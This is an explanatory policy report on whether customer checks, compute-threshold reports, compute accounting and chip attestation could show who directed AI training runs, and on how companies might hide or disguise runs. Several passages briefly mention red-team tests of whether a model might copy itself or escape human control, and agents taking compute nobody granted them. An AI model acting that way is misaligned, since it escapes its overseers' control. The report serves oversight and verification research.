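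Shell companies, which exist on paper and do little or no business, can hide the person behind them even when every document a bank or cloud provider checks is genuine. To test how easy it is to obtain one, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as clients and emailed company-formation firms in many countries. They varied the messages so that some clients should have aroused suspicion, and recorded whether each firm asked for proof of identity. Many of the firms that replied did not ask for the documents that international standards require.

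The result applies to compute only indirectly, because those firms sell a cheap product by email. Cloud contracts worth tens of millions of dollars usually involve a sales team, and Egan and Heim suggest that providers may already investigate such customers to make sure they can pay. But a provider has little commercial reason to ask who is behind a customer that pays on time. If it relies on company papers, it also repeats any mistakes made by the firm that set up the company.

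Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal duty on companies to report their beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would reduce the problem. The duty now helps little, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Banks must still collect information about the owners of business accounts, but the Treasury's financial crime unit has proposed three changes to those requirements, including how often banks must collect it, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

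Ownership tests also miss people by design. No more than four people can each own 25% of a company, and a company with many small shareholders may have no owner at that level. The 2024 proposal would then rely on "substantial control", which is harder to establish from documents. The Bureau of Industry and Security used a different test in its Affiliates Rule for exports, which extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm at least half owned by one or more of them together. It suspended the rule for a year from November 2025. The same customer could therefore pass one ownership test and fail another, even though the same people were using the chips.

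A cloud customer could do something similar to structuring by dividing a large project among several accounts or providers, so that no single one handles much of it. Egan and Heim reply that a big training run needs thousands of chips on one fast network and that providers notice orders of that size. They expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or far above it. Their argument is convincing for a single large run. It is much less convincing for experiments, because forty small tests of data mixtures can run on separate accounts almost as well as on one. Experiments take up most research compute at the companies that Epoch AI examined.

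Providers could catch more of this by comparing customer lists. American competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals, so Egan and Heim suggest official guidance and the use of private set intersection. This cryptographic technique lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

### Objections on privacy and cost

Companies that rent compute to develop AI don't want a provider inspecting their code and data, which may be their most valuable secrets. Egan and Heim answer that a KYC scheme doesn't need such inspection. The provider already knows from the order and the bill what type of chips the customer uses, for how many hours, and how the chips are connected. This is a good answer if the aim is to establish who the customer is and how much compute it uses. But the code and data include most of the evidence of what people chose and why,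 so leaving them uninspected limits what the scheme could reveal about human direction.

The customer file is sensitive too. Under the 2024 proposal, it could contain a person's home address, payment details and a dated list of the internet addresses from which they logged in. The proposal would therefore have required providers to restrict the file to employees who need it, using encryption or similar methods, and to keep it from third parties unless the rule or another law allowed the disclosure. These limits are sensible, but the file could still be stolen during the years a provider would have to keep it.

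Cost is the objection with the most evidence. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in the United States, and $274.1 billion worldwide, on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Their scheme would avoid most of this cost by covering only a few very large customers of a few rich providers. The 2024 proposal lost that advantage by covering foreign customers of any size, including those on free trials, though a provider with an approved programme against abuse could be exempted from the identity checks. Egan and Heim had suggested a compromise, with light checks for everyone and thorough ones above a compute threshold, and this still looks like the better design.

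American providers might also lose business to less demanding competitors abroad. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed agreeing on similar rules with other countries to prevent this. The 2026 rule instead relies on access to chips. A data centre in Norway or Malaysia that wants advanced chips based on American technology has to follow the rule wherever its owners are, so customers are less able to avoid the checks by moving to a foreign provider than they would have been under the 2024 proposal. Many foreign companies must therefore investigate their customers' owners to serve American policy. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked data centres. BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027. Bureaucracy Times points out that BIS has not published its evidence for choosing the five countries, and asks how anyone will measure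 whether the controls work.

### What Birch's file would contain

Suppose Alder is a Singaporean company, its founder owns 40% of it, and the 2024 proposal had become law. Birch's file would name Alder and its founder, and contain the company's address, its bank account and a list of internet addresses. The 2026 rule would add a finding on whether Alder has a parent company in a listed country.

The file identifies the paying customer, one of the five roles, very well. It might include the heads of research and finance if Birch decided they had substantial control over the company. It would not include the engineer who submitted the job or the research manager who approved it. The founder might never have heard of the data-mixture comparison. Like the invoice, the file would be the same if an agent had submitted the job and a program had approved it.

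A customer file records some human choices, mostly the provider's. If Birch turned down a customer because it couldn't establish who owned the company, and the chips went to someone else, Birch's decision about who got access to compute changed what the chips did. Egan and Heim's proposed record of refusals would preserve evidence of this kind, provided that a person at Birch, not an automated screening tool, made the decision.

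Companies that run jobs on their own chips have no customer to identify. Google and Meta, for example, use much of the compute they own. Egan and Heim thought such companies might also keep records under a know-your-customer scheme, but that the government would probably need new legal authority to require this.

The know-your-customer file is mainly useful to an investigator because it identifies the company that holds the scheduler entry, the portal log and the approval request. A court or regulator can then demand those records from the company.

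## What do reports on training runs above a compute threshold reveal?

Customer checks miss companies that train models on their own chips, but governments can learn of this training by requiring developers to report every run above a set amount of compute. Such a report strongly suggests that a company carried out or planned a very large run. It is weak evidence of human direction, because the main reporting rules have no field for who proposed or approved the run, and most computing falls far below the threshold.

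### What the 2023 order required

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, contained the first American rule of this kind. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models", and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

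The order supplied interim thresholds until Commerce could set its own.

| What the rule covered | Threshold | Rough scale |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training | 400 jobs like Alder's data-mixture comparison |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations in training | Two-fifths of Alder's job |
| Clusters in a single data centre, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second | A theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic |

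Developers had to report any training under way or planned, including how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces) and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power each had.

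The reports on planned training come closest to evidence of human direction, because a plan that exists before a run starts is better evidence of a choice than a log entry made afterwards. But the order did not require a company to state who had made the plan, who had approved it or what else the company had considered. The red-team results had to cover whether a model might copy itself or spread, so the government could have learned a good deal about a model's potential to escape human control without learning who had chosen to train it.

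### The quarterly notices proposed in 2024

Within the Commerce Department, BIS sent a mandatory survey to developers in January 2024. That September it proposed to make the reports routine, in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The process would have had four steps:

1. Every quarter, a company would email BIS if it was conducting a training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations or acquiring a very large cluster, or planned to do either within six months.
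2. BIS would send questions about the company's training plans, weights, security and test results. The company would have 30 days to answer.
3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing more to report would confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

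A notice due on 15 April would cover everything the company planned until 15 October. If a run appeared in April's notice but not in July's, BIS would know that the plan had changed. The change would be evidence of human direction if people had decided on it. But a shortage of chips could also have caused the change, and the company would not routinely have to explain why the run was missing.

Under the proposed rule, BIS's questions had to address the listed subjects but "may not be limited to" them, so officials could have asked who approved a run without changing the rule. The Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reports, would have kept the answers confidential.

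The proposal also redefined a cluster, dropping the condition that all the machines sit in one data centre and raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits a second. The new definition would have stopped companies from avoiding the rule by splitting tightly connected chips between two buildings. BIS planned a separate survey for biological models.

The rule was still a proposal when President Trump took office. He revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Another order that month directed officials to review everything the government had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025).

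### How large is 10<sup>26</sup>?

Researchers usually estimate the compute in a training run from the size of the model and the amount of data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the data. For each token, the model multiplies a value by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. BIS's proposal also counted one multiplication and one addition as two operations.

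Meta, for example, trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a little over a third of the American threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The estimate leaves out some of the computation needed to handle long texts. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, it should count only the parameters used. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, it would need about 330 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

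To convert operations into time, suppose that a developer has 30,000 H100s, that each can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and that the run reaches 40% of that speed:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (30,000 × 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days

This assumes that all the chips work for the whole period and that none uses the shortcut for skipping zeros. At 30% of peak speed, the run would take 130 days. An H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so an 8-bit run at 40% of peak speed would take about 49 days. The threshold, unlike the export-control measure TPP, counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

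The 97-day run would use about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $140 million, which a senior person would have to approve in most companies. The 30,000 chips would be well below the order's cluster threshold, so the developer would have had to report the run but not the cluster.

For the largest developers, 10<sup>26</sup> operations is no longer an exceptional amount of compute. If OpenAI used half of the compute it had at the end of 2025 for research, at the same efficiency, that half could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under three and a half days.

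### The duties that exist now

European Union law still sets a compute threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and state laws in California and New York set one of 10<sup>26</sup> (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with compute above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than its size suggests. The notice needs only enough information to show that the model meets the threshold.

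Providers must also keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, including the compute used, the training time, and the main design choices with the reasons for them. These reasons are the closest thing in these laws to a record of why a company trained a model as it did. They would be better evidence with a name and a date, because a company can write them after the run and an AI system can draft them.

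California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the National Law Review. "Initiated" refers to the company, not to the engineer who submitted the job. The law covers a developer once training begins, before the model is finished.

Most of the public information arrives later. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* says that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model. The report contains the release date, the kinds of output the model produces, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A company that trains a model and then abandons it would not need to publish one. Summaries of risk assessments for models that a developer uses internally go to the state's emergency office and stay confidential, according to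 an analysis by the California State Assembly.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that describes how they review risks when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The framework gives some information about how a company makes decisions, but those decisions are about using a finished model. It also describes a general procedure, so a company could follow it without recording who approved any particular training run.

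Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish but must keep the full version for five years, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. An investigator could find an approver's name there only if the company had included it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. One amendment changed the test for which companies count as large developers from compute to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The definition of a frontier model still uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

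The New York law goes further than California's in requiring people's names. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. If the developer or its parent is publicly traded, the list covers only owners of 50% or more. The statement must also include a contact person's name.

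The 5% test would reveal many more owners than the 25% test in the 2024 proposal for cloud customers. An owner of 5% may have no say over training, though, and the contact may be a lawyer, so the statement has the same weakness as the file that Birch would keep on Alder. But the developer files the statement directly, and the rule applies even to developers that own their chips.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can look at approval requests and budgets that no public report contains. But they might not, since they could check a company's safety procedures without asking who started a training run.

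Current federal arrangements are voluntary. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up classified government reviews of what the most capable models can do. Developers may share a model for up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers: companies promise to monitor their models during training and deployment, give an internal team the power to check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the results. The accord has no compute threshold. Duball's *White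 House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported that the government announced no way to enforce it.

The companies later agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

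In the accord, companies promise to ensure that their models do not "access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise is more relevant to human direction than any threshold is. It would presumably cover an agent that took computing time nobody had granted it, but it would not cover an agent that used a budget its managers had given it and then forgotten.

| Measure | Applies to | Can the reader learn who decided on a run, who approved it, or how? |
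|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the 2024 proposal (no longer in force) | Runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for biological models | No field for either person. Notices of planned runs would have shown that a plan existed. |
| EU AI Act | Models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | No field for either person. The documentation includes reasons for design choices. |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | No field for either person. Large developers describe how they decide on deployment. |
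| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Names of owners and a contact, but no field for who decided on or approved a run. |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Only if auditors examine approvals. |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | No commitment to record either. Board committees will receive reports on safety controls. |

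### What the thresholds miss

Experiments are the largest omission from these reports. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on serving users. Only around a tenth of the research and development money paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, other research and unreleased models.

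Those figures are now out of date. Epoch AI more recently estimated that research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If a tenth of that still went to final runs, they used about 5% of the company's total compute. Some unreleased models may also have crossed the threshold, so reports could cover somewhat more. Even so, Alder could run its data-mixture comparison 400 times, using as much compute as one reportable run, without having to report any of it.

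Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its parameters are adjusted according to how well it did, makes it uncertain how much compute counts toward a threshold. The California and New York laws add the compute for this stage to that of the original run (New York's definition appears in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). BIS's proposal also treated reinforcement learning as training, but applied its threshold to "any AI model training run". A company that used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the first stage and 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning could have argued that these were two runs and that neither was reportable.

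Another difficulty is that the model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If a developer keeps one attempt in four, all of the same length, then for every token the model learns from, the developer uses about eight operations per parameter to produce attempts and six for learning. A count that left out the attempts would miss more than half of the work.

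Compute used to serve users, the other half of OpenAI's total, doesn't count towards a training threshold. Neither does compute used by AI agents, because when an agent reads results, thinks of an experiment and writes the code for it, the chips are running a finished model. A company could hand much of its research planning to agents, and the compute they used for it would never appear in a report on training runs.

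Thresholds also become outdated as developers learn to reach the same performance with less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, performance that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to reach would take 10<sup>25</sup> a little over two years later. Their data end in 2023, before AI systems did much AI research, and the pace may be faster now.

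California's legislature acknowledged part of the problem in SB 53. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in the future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The state's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, so the compute threshold can change.

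The most serious problem with using these reports as evidence of human direction is that they cover the largest runs, which people are most likely to have chosen themselves. Executives are more likely to discuss a $140 million run than a $340,000 experiment, which is about what Alder's job would cost at the same rate. If agents went from starting a tenth of Alder's experiments to starting nearly all of them, the company's reports could stay the same.

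### The case for a cheap first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these limits. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that regulators should use compute to decide which models to examine more closely, but not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take. Compute suits this first step because more of it generally makes a model more capable, and because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when no one can yet test the model. Companies also already track compute because they pay for it.

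Sara Hooker argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, so a fixed threshold will select the wrong models. Her argument is persuasive against a threshold that stays the same for years or is the only test, but less so against one that regulators revise and follow with other questions, as BIS planned to do.

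The 2024 proposal would have affected few companies and required little work from them. BIS expected it to apply to between zero and 15 companies, and estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering its survey. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months of one person's work.

A public threshold also lets companies know whether a rule applies to them. The criteria for the federal reviews that began in 2026 are secret. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* suggests a public screen, based on compute or capabilities, so that developers can tell whether they are subject to review. The detailed tests could stay classified.

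To learn whether humans directed the training runs above a compute threshold, regulators would have to ask different questions. A regulator that already receives notice of a dozen planned runs could ask who proposed each one, who could have refused it and what the chips would otherwise have been used for. Officials could interview the people named and compare their answers with the company's approval records. They could do the same for a random sample of smaller jobs, to cover experiments below the threshold. These checks would depend on the company's list of jobs being complete, and a company could hide a run by leaving it off the list.

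## Can an outsider check that the records cover all the computing?

Compute accounting is a proposed way to check whether a company has left jobs off its list. An outsider works out how much computing the company's chips could have done and compares that with the total used by the jobs the company declared. The method could rule out a large hidden training run, but engineers have only partly built the tools it needs. Existing designs also don't record who chose each job.

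The outsider might be an auditor, a regulator or another country. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes the size and speed of a developer's compute among the claims one party might check about another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the research organisation RAND, argues that chips are easier to account for than electricity, which has many other uses, or data and algorithms, which take up almost no space.

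### How the balance works

Suppose Alder rents a whole data centre from Birch, and an inspector wants to check a 30-day month. The inspector would take four steps:

1. Count the chips in the building and compare them with a register.
2. Multiply the number of chips by the hours in the month to get the total capacity.
3. Obtain a ledger from Alder that lists every workload, with its chips and running time, and every period when chips stood idle.
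4. Subtract the ledger's total from the capacity.

As a formula:

unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − declared chip-hours − idle chip-hours

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (10,000 chips × 720 hours) | 7,200,000 |
| Declared workloads | 6,900,000 |
| Declared idle time | 250,000 |
| Unexplained | 50,000 |

If the chips are H100s and each ran at its full speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the unexplained time would amount to 50,000 × 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That is 0.18% of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in American state laws. With the same gap every month, Alder would need 46 years to complete one reportable run in secret. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the gap would equal about 29% of the computing in the data-mixture comparison. The gap is therefore far too small for a large training run but big enough for a useful experiment.

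The gap doesn't have to be zero. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data centre's operator has to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain to break the rule in question. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, but they write in their own names.)

The idle time needs checking too, because it is five times as large as the gap and Alder could have used it for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest an electricity meter on each server, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging to reveal interference. Birch's bills would give the inspector another total to compare. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that a provider convert billed chip-hours into operations by assuming a standard share of peak speed if it can't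 measure the actual share.

### When the hours add up but the work doesn't

A company could also declare a real job but exaggerate how long it took. If an efficient version of the job needs 140 hours and the ledger shows 200, the chips had 60 hours available for other work. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this.

One option is to assume that every job ran efficiently and divide its declared operations by the number that a chip could realistically perform in an hour. For Alder's comparison, assuming 50% of peak speed would account for about 138,000 of the 172,032 chip-hours. The other 34,000 would look suspicious, even though Alder had hidden nothing and its code was just slower than the inspector expected. Jobs reach anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of peak speed, so the inspector would need good data on similar jobs to avoid such false alarms.

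Another method is to estimate operations from the electricity the chips use. This is difficult because the energy per operation depends on the kind of arithmetic, the movement of data and even the temperature. Meta's speed in training Llama 3, for example, varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day. The remaining option is to compare the pattern of power use or data traffic with the pattern the declared job should produce, though a company might be able to imitate that pattern while using fewer chip-hours.

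Chips also repeat some operations during training, because recalculating a number can be more efficient than storing it. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a company declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but its chips perform 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The difference could come from this repetition or from hidden work.

All these estimates have a margin of error. A 5% error in the example would be 360,000 chip-hours, about twice the size of Alder's comparison. Baker and colleagues accept that external measurements suit cases where a small undeclared share is tolerable.

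### Spot checks by running jobs again

The balance can reveal a missing entry but not an invented one. If Alder hid a job of 50,000 chip-hours by recording a fictitious one of the same size, the totals would still match. The inspector therefore has to test some entries by rerunning parts of the declared jobs.

An inspector can check a training run by repeating part of it, because developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights partway through. The inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, starts from the earlier one, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the later one. For computing that served users, the inspector can repeat a random sample of requests. For a physics simulation, the inspector can restart from one of its saved states.

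A fairly small sample is enough to catch widespread false entries. If a fraction *f* of equal-sized entries is false and the inspector tests *n* of them at random, then:

chance of testing at least one false entry = 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of entries are false, the chance that a random sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. The sample size needed barely depends on the length of the ledger. Dividing the 6.9 million declared chip-hours into pieces of 100 would give 69,000 entries, and re-running 300 of them would take 30,000 chip-hours, less than half a percent of the original computing. If only 0.1% of entries were false, the inspector would need to test about 3,000 to have the same chance of finding one.

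The pieces should be equal in size, or the company could put all its false hours into one big entry that the sample would probably miss. The company also has to hand over the ledger before it learns which entries the inspector will test. The 95% figure holds only if a re-run always exposes a false entry. If re-runs exposed false entries only half the time, the chance of catching the company would fall to about 78%.

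A successful re-run confirms that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, so it can confirm the model's design, training data and run settings. It doesn't prove that the original chips did the work as many times as the ledger records, or that the work was useful. Baker and colleagues list several ways to cheat, such as declaring one job twice, padding a program with calculations whose results are never used, or joining pieces of different runs into one.

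Inspectors could respond by searching for near-duplicates and scanning code for padding. They could also require the company to train on data in a random order, and test whether a checkpoint has memorised the data it was supposedly trained on last. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. A random order is impossible when the model generates its training data as it goes, as in much reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily. The checks are therefore weaker for that kind of training.

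### Why a re-run needs a place both sides trust

Re-running a job requires the company's code, data and weights, which someone could steal if the inspector took them away. But if the company re-ran the job on its own machines, it could fake the result.

The proposed answer is a trusted cluster, a small data centre that both sides help guard. The inspector supplies the chips and protects them from tampering. The company controls everything that leaves the building, including storage devices in people's pockets and radio signals from the equipment. The cluster has no internet connection, and the inspector might take out only a result of "pass" or "fail".

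Re-running even an honestly reported job may not reproduce its results exactly, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Baker and colleagues believe that developers could make the computing that serves users exactly repeatable, partly by using whole-number arithmetic. For training, an inspector would probably have to distinguish ordinary random differences from signs of cheating.

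Checking could also expose users' secrets, because repeating a sample of requests requires storing them, and they might include medical records or company plans. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the requests for only a few days, or storing a small random sample. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% or less to the cost of answering the requests, so privacy is a much bigger obstacle than money.

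Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about secrecy. They call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order" and point out that governments may come to guard AI code as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. Their alternative is to let inspectors read the code themselves, which would need little new equipment but expose far more information.

### From Shavit's design to six layers

The modern proposals build on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In Shavit's design, chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, developers keep a transcript of each training run, and a directory records who owns the chips. Inspectors examine a sample of chips, match the snapshots to the transcripts and re-run random segments. The aim is to detect large training runs that break agreed rules without monitoring people's personal computers.

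Scher and Thiergart combined re-running with other ways to classify what chips do, so that a data centre could account for many kinds of work. Baker and colleagues then divided the problem into four questions: whether declared jobs took place as described, whether they followed the rules, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether anyone has hidden data centres. Re-running helps check whether declarations are accurate, and compute accounting deals with undeclared work in known data centres. A cheat will look for the weakest of the four checks, so fully accounting for the work in known data centres is of little use if nobody looks for hidden chips.

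Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle address all four questions.

| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared computing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Attackers may be able to break the security of existing chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data that chips exchange | The most thorough taps would require redesigned hardware |
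| Sensors outside chips | Meters supply the measurements for compute accounting | Estimates of computing from physical measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report work that the company left out | A small, loyal group may keep the secret |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors find answers that contradict the declarations | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies find hidden data centres or false declarations | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

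The layers that rely on staff work better when more people are involved. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 named 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini named 1,254. But Baker and colleagues warn that automation could reduce these numbers. If agents planned and ran most of a company's experiments, fewer employees would know enough to notice an experiment missing from the ledger.

### How soon could this work?

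Baker and colleagues found a plausible response to every problem they identified, and they think states could eventually become confident in such checks. But they expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Sensors alone would be a large project, since precise measurements might require one for every chip. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation. In early 2025, most of the technical problems the paper lists were receiving little or no work.

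Scher and Thiergart rate a register of what chips are used for as highly feasible within a year. They give compute accounting a medium rating within a year, and re-running jobs the same rating after one to five years of development. A medium rating means the method needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. Since compute accounting partly relies on re-running jobs, the shorter estimate makes sense only if inspectors at first confirm jobs in other ways, such as by reading code. Scher and Thiergart also assume a political commitment like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions "very optimistic" and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

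Both reports consider an extreme case, in which a government might spend billions of dollars on deception. An auditor with legal access to one company has an easier task, and could begin with existing scheduler logs, invoices and electricity bills. Comparing these would show whether the company's ordinary records are roughly consistent, but would not expose a sophisticated fraud.

### Hidden chips and disguised work

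A balance covers only the chips the inspector knows about. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post about a review of eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, treats detecting hidden capacity as the problem that determines whether enforcement works.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Satellites may fail to distinguish an AI data centre from another industrial building. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip there and check later that it was where its owner claimed. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and encourage builders and suppliers to report secret sites. The case for tracking is persuasive for new chips, but manufacturers had already sold millions of chips before anyone proposed to track them. Shavit's design has the same difficulty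 with older chips.

A company could also misdescribe the work it does on declared chips, for example by presenting training as weather forecasting. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors re-run such jobs, examine the code, or ask the company to use other kinds of chips for work unrelated to AI. They add that it should arouse suspicion if an AI company claims to have used $1 billion worth of compute on weather simulations.

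Training disguised as serving users is harder to detect, because both consist of basic arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The groups could still answer text requests but couldn't exchange data quickly enough to train a large model together. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. But the restriction would do little to prevent experiments. One group of 128 chips provides 92,160 chip-hours in a month, more than half of what Alder's comparison needed.

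Inspectors could instead measure a chip's power use while reading the code it is running, and later look for departures from that pattern. If they can't read the code first, a state could probably disguise training as something else by accepting a modest loss of speed, perhaps 20%.

### Who chose the jobs in the ledger?

Under Baker and colleagues' framework, companies would declare their models, data and code, along with technical details such as intermediate results. Shavit's transcripts contain settings, data and checkpoints. Neither design includes an entry for who started or approved a job, which is understandable because both are meant to enforce rules about models and training. Baker and colleagues mention the people who order a job mainly as possible whistleblowers, in a list of those who would know about a violation.

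*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that come closer to recording an approver, because they could block a large training run until several states approved it. But a government's approval would not show whether anyone at the company had chosen the run.

Even if Alder's ledger explained all 7.2 million chip-hours and every re-run succeeded, the totals would be the same whether engineers or agents had chosen the jobs. Adding the initiator and approver to every entry would make the balance much more useful, because Alder could no longer report only the jobs that a manager had approved. With 50,000 chip-hours unexplained, the missing jobs could change the share of computing attributed to people by at most 0.7 percentage points.

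The inspector would still need to check the names separately, because re-running the data-mixture comparison would produce much the same model whether an engineer or an agent had submitted it, and whether or not the research manager had read the request. That check would require the portal and approval records, and the manager's own account.

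## What can a chip prove about the job it ran?

Alder's own staff or software could edit its ledger and logs. A chip can supply evidence that is harder to forge, because it can sign a statement with a secret key that nobody at Alder knows. Such a statement, called a hardware attestation, describes the device and the software running on it. It can show that a genuine H100 started with an unaltered copy of certain software. With further development, it could also show that particular people's keys were used to approve a job, but not that those people considered the job.

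### How attestation works

A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer uses a secret private key to produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to that message. If someone changes a single character of the message, the check fails.

Suppose an auditor wants to know what is running on one of the chips that Alder rents. With Nvidia's recent chips, the process goes roughly like this:

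1. At the factory, Nvidia fixes a secret key in the chip.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, has a valid signature. It also records a measurement of the software, which is a cryptographic hash.
3. The auditor sends the chip a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it.
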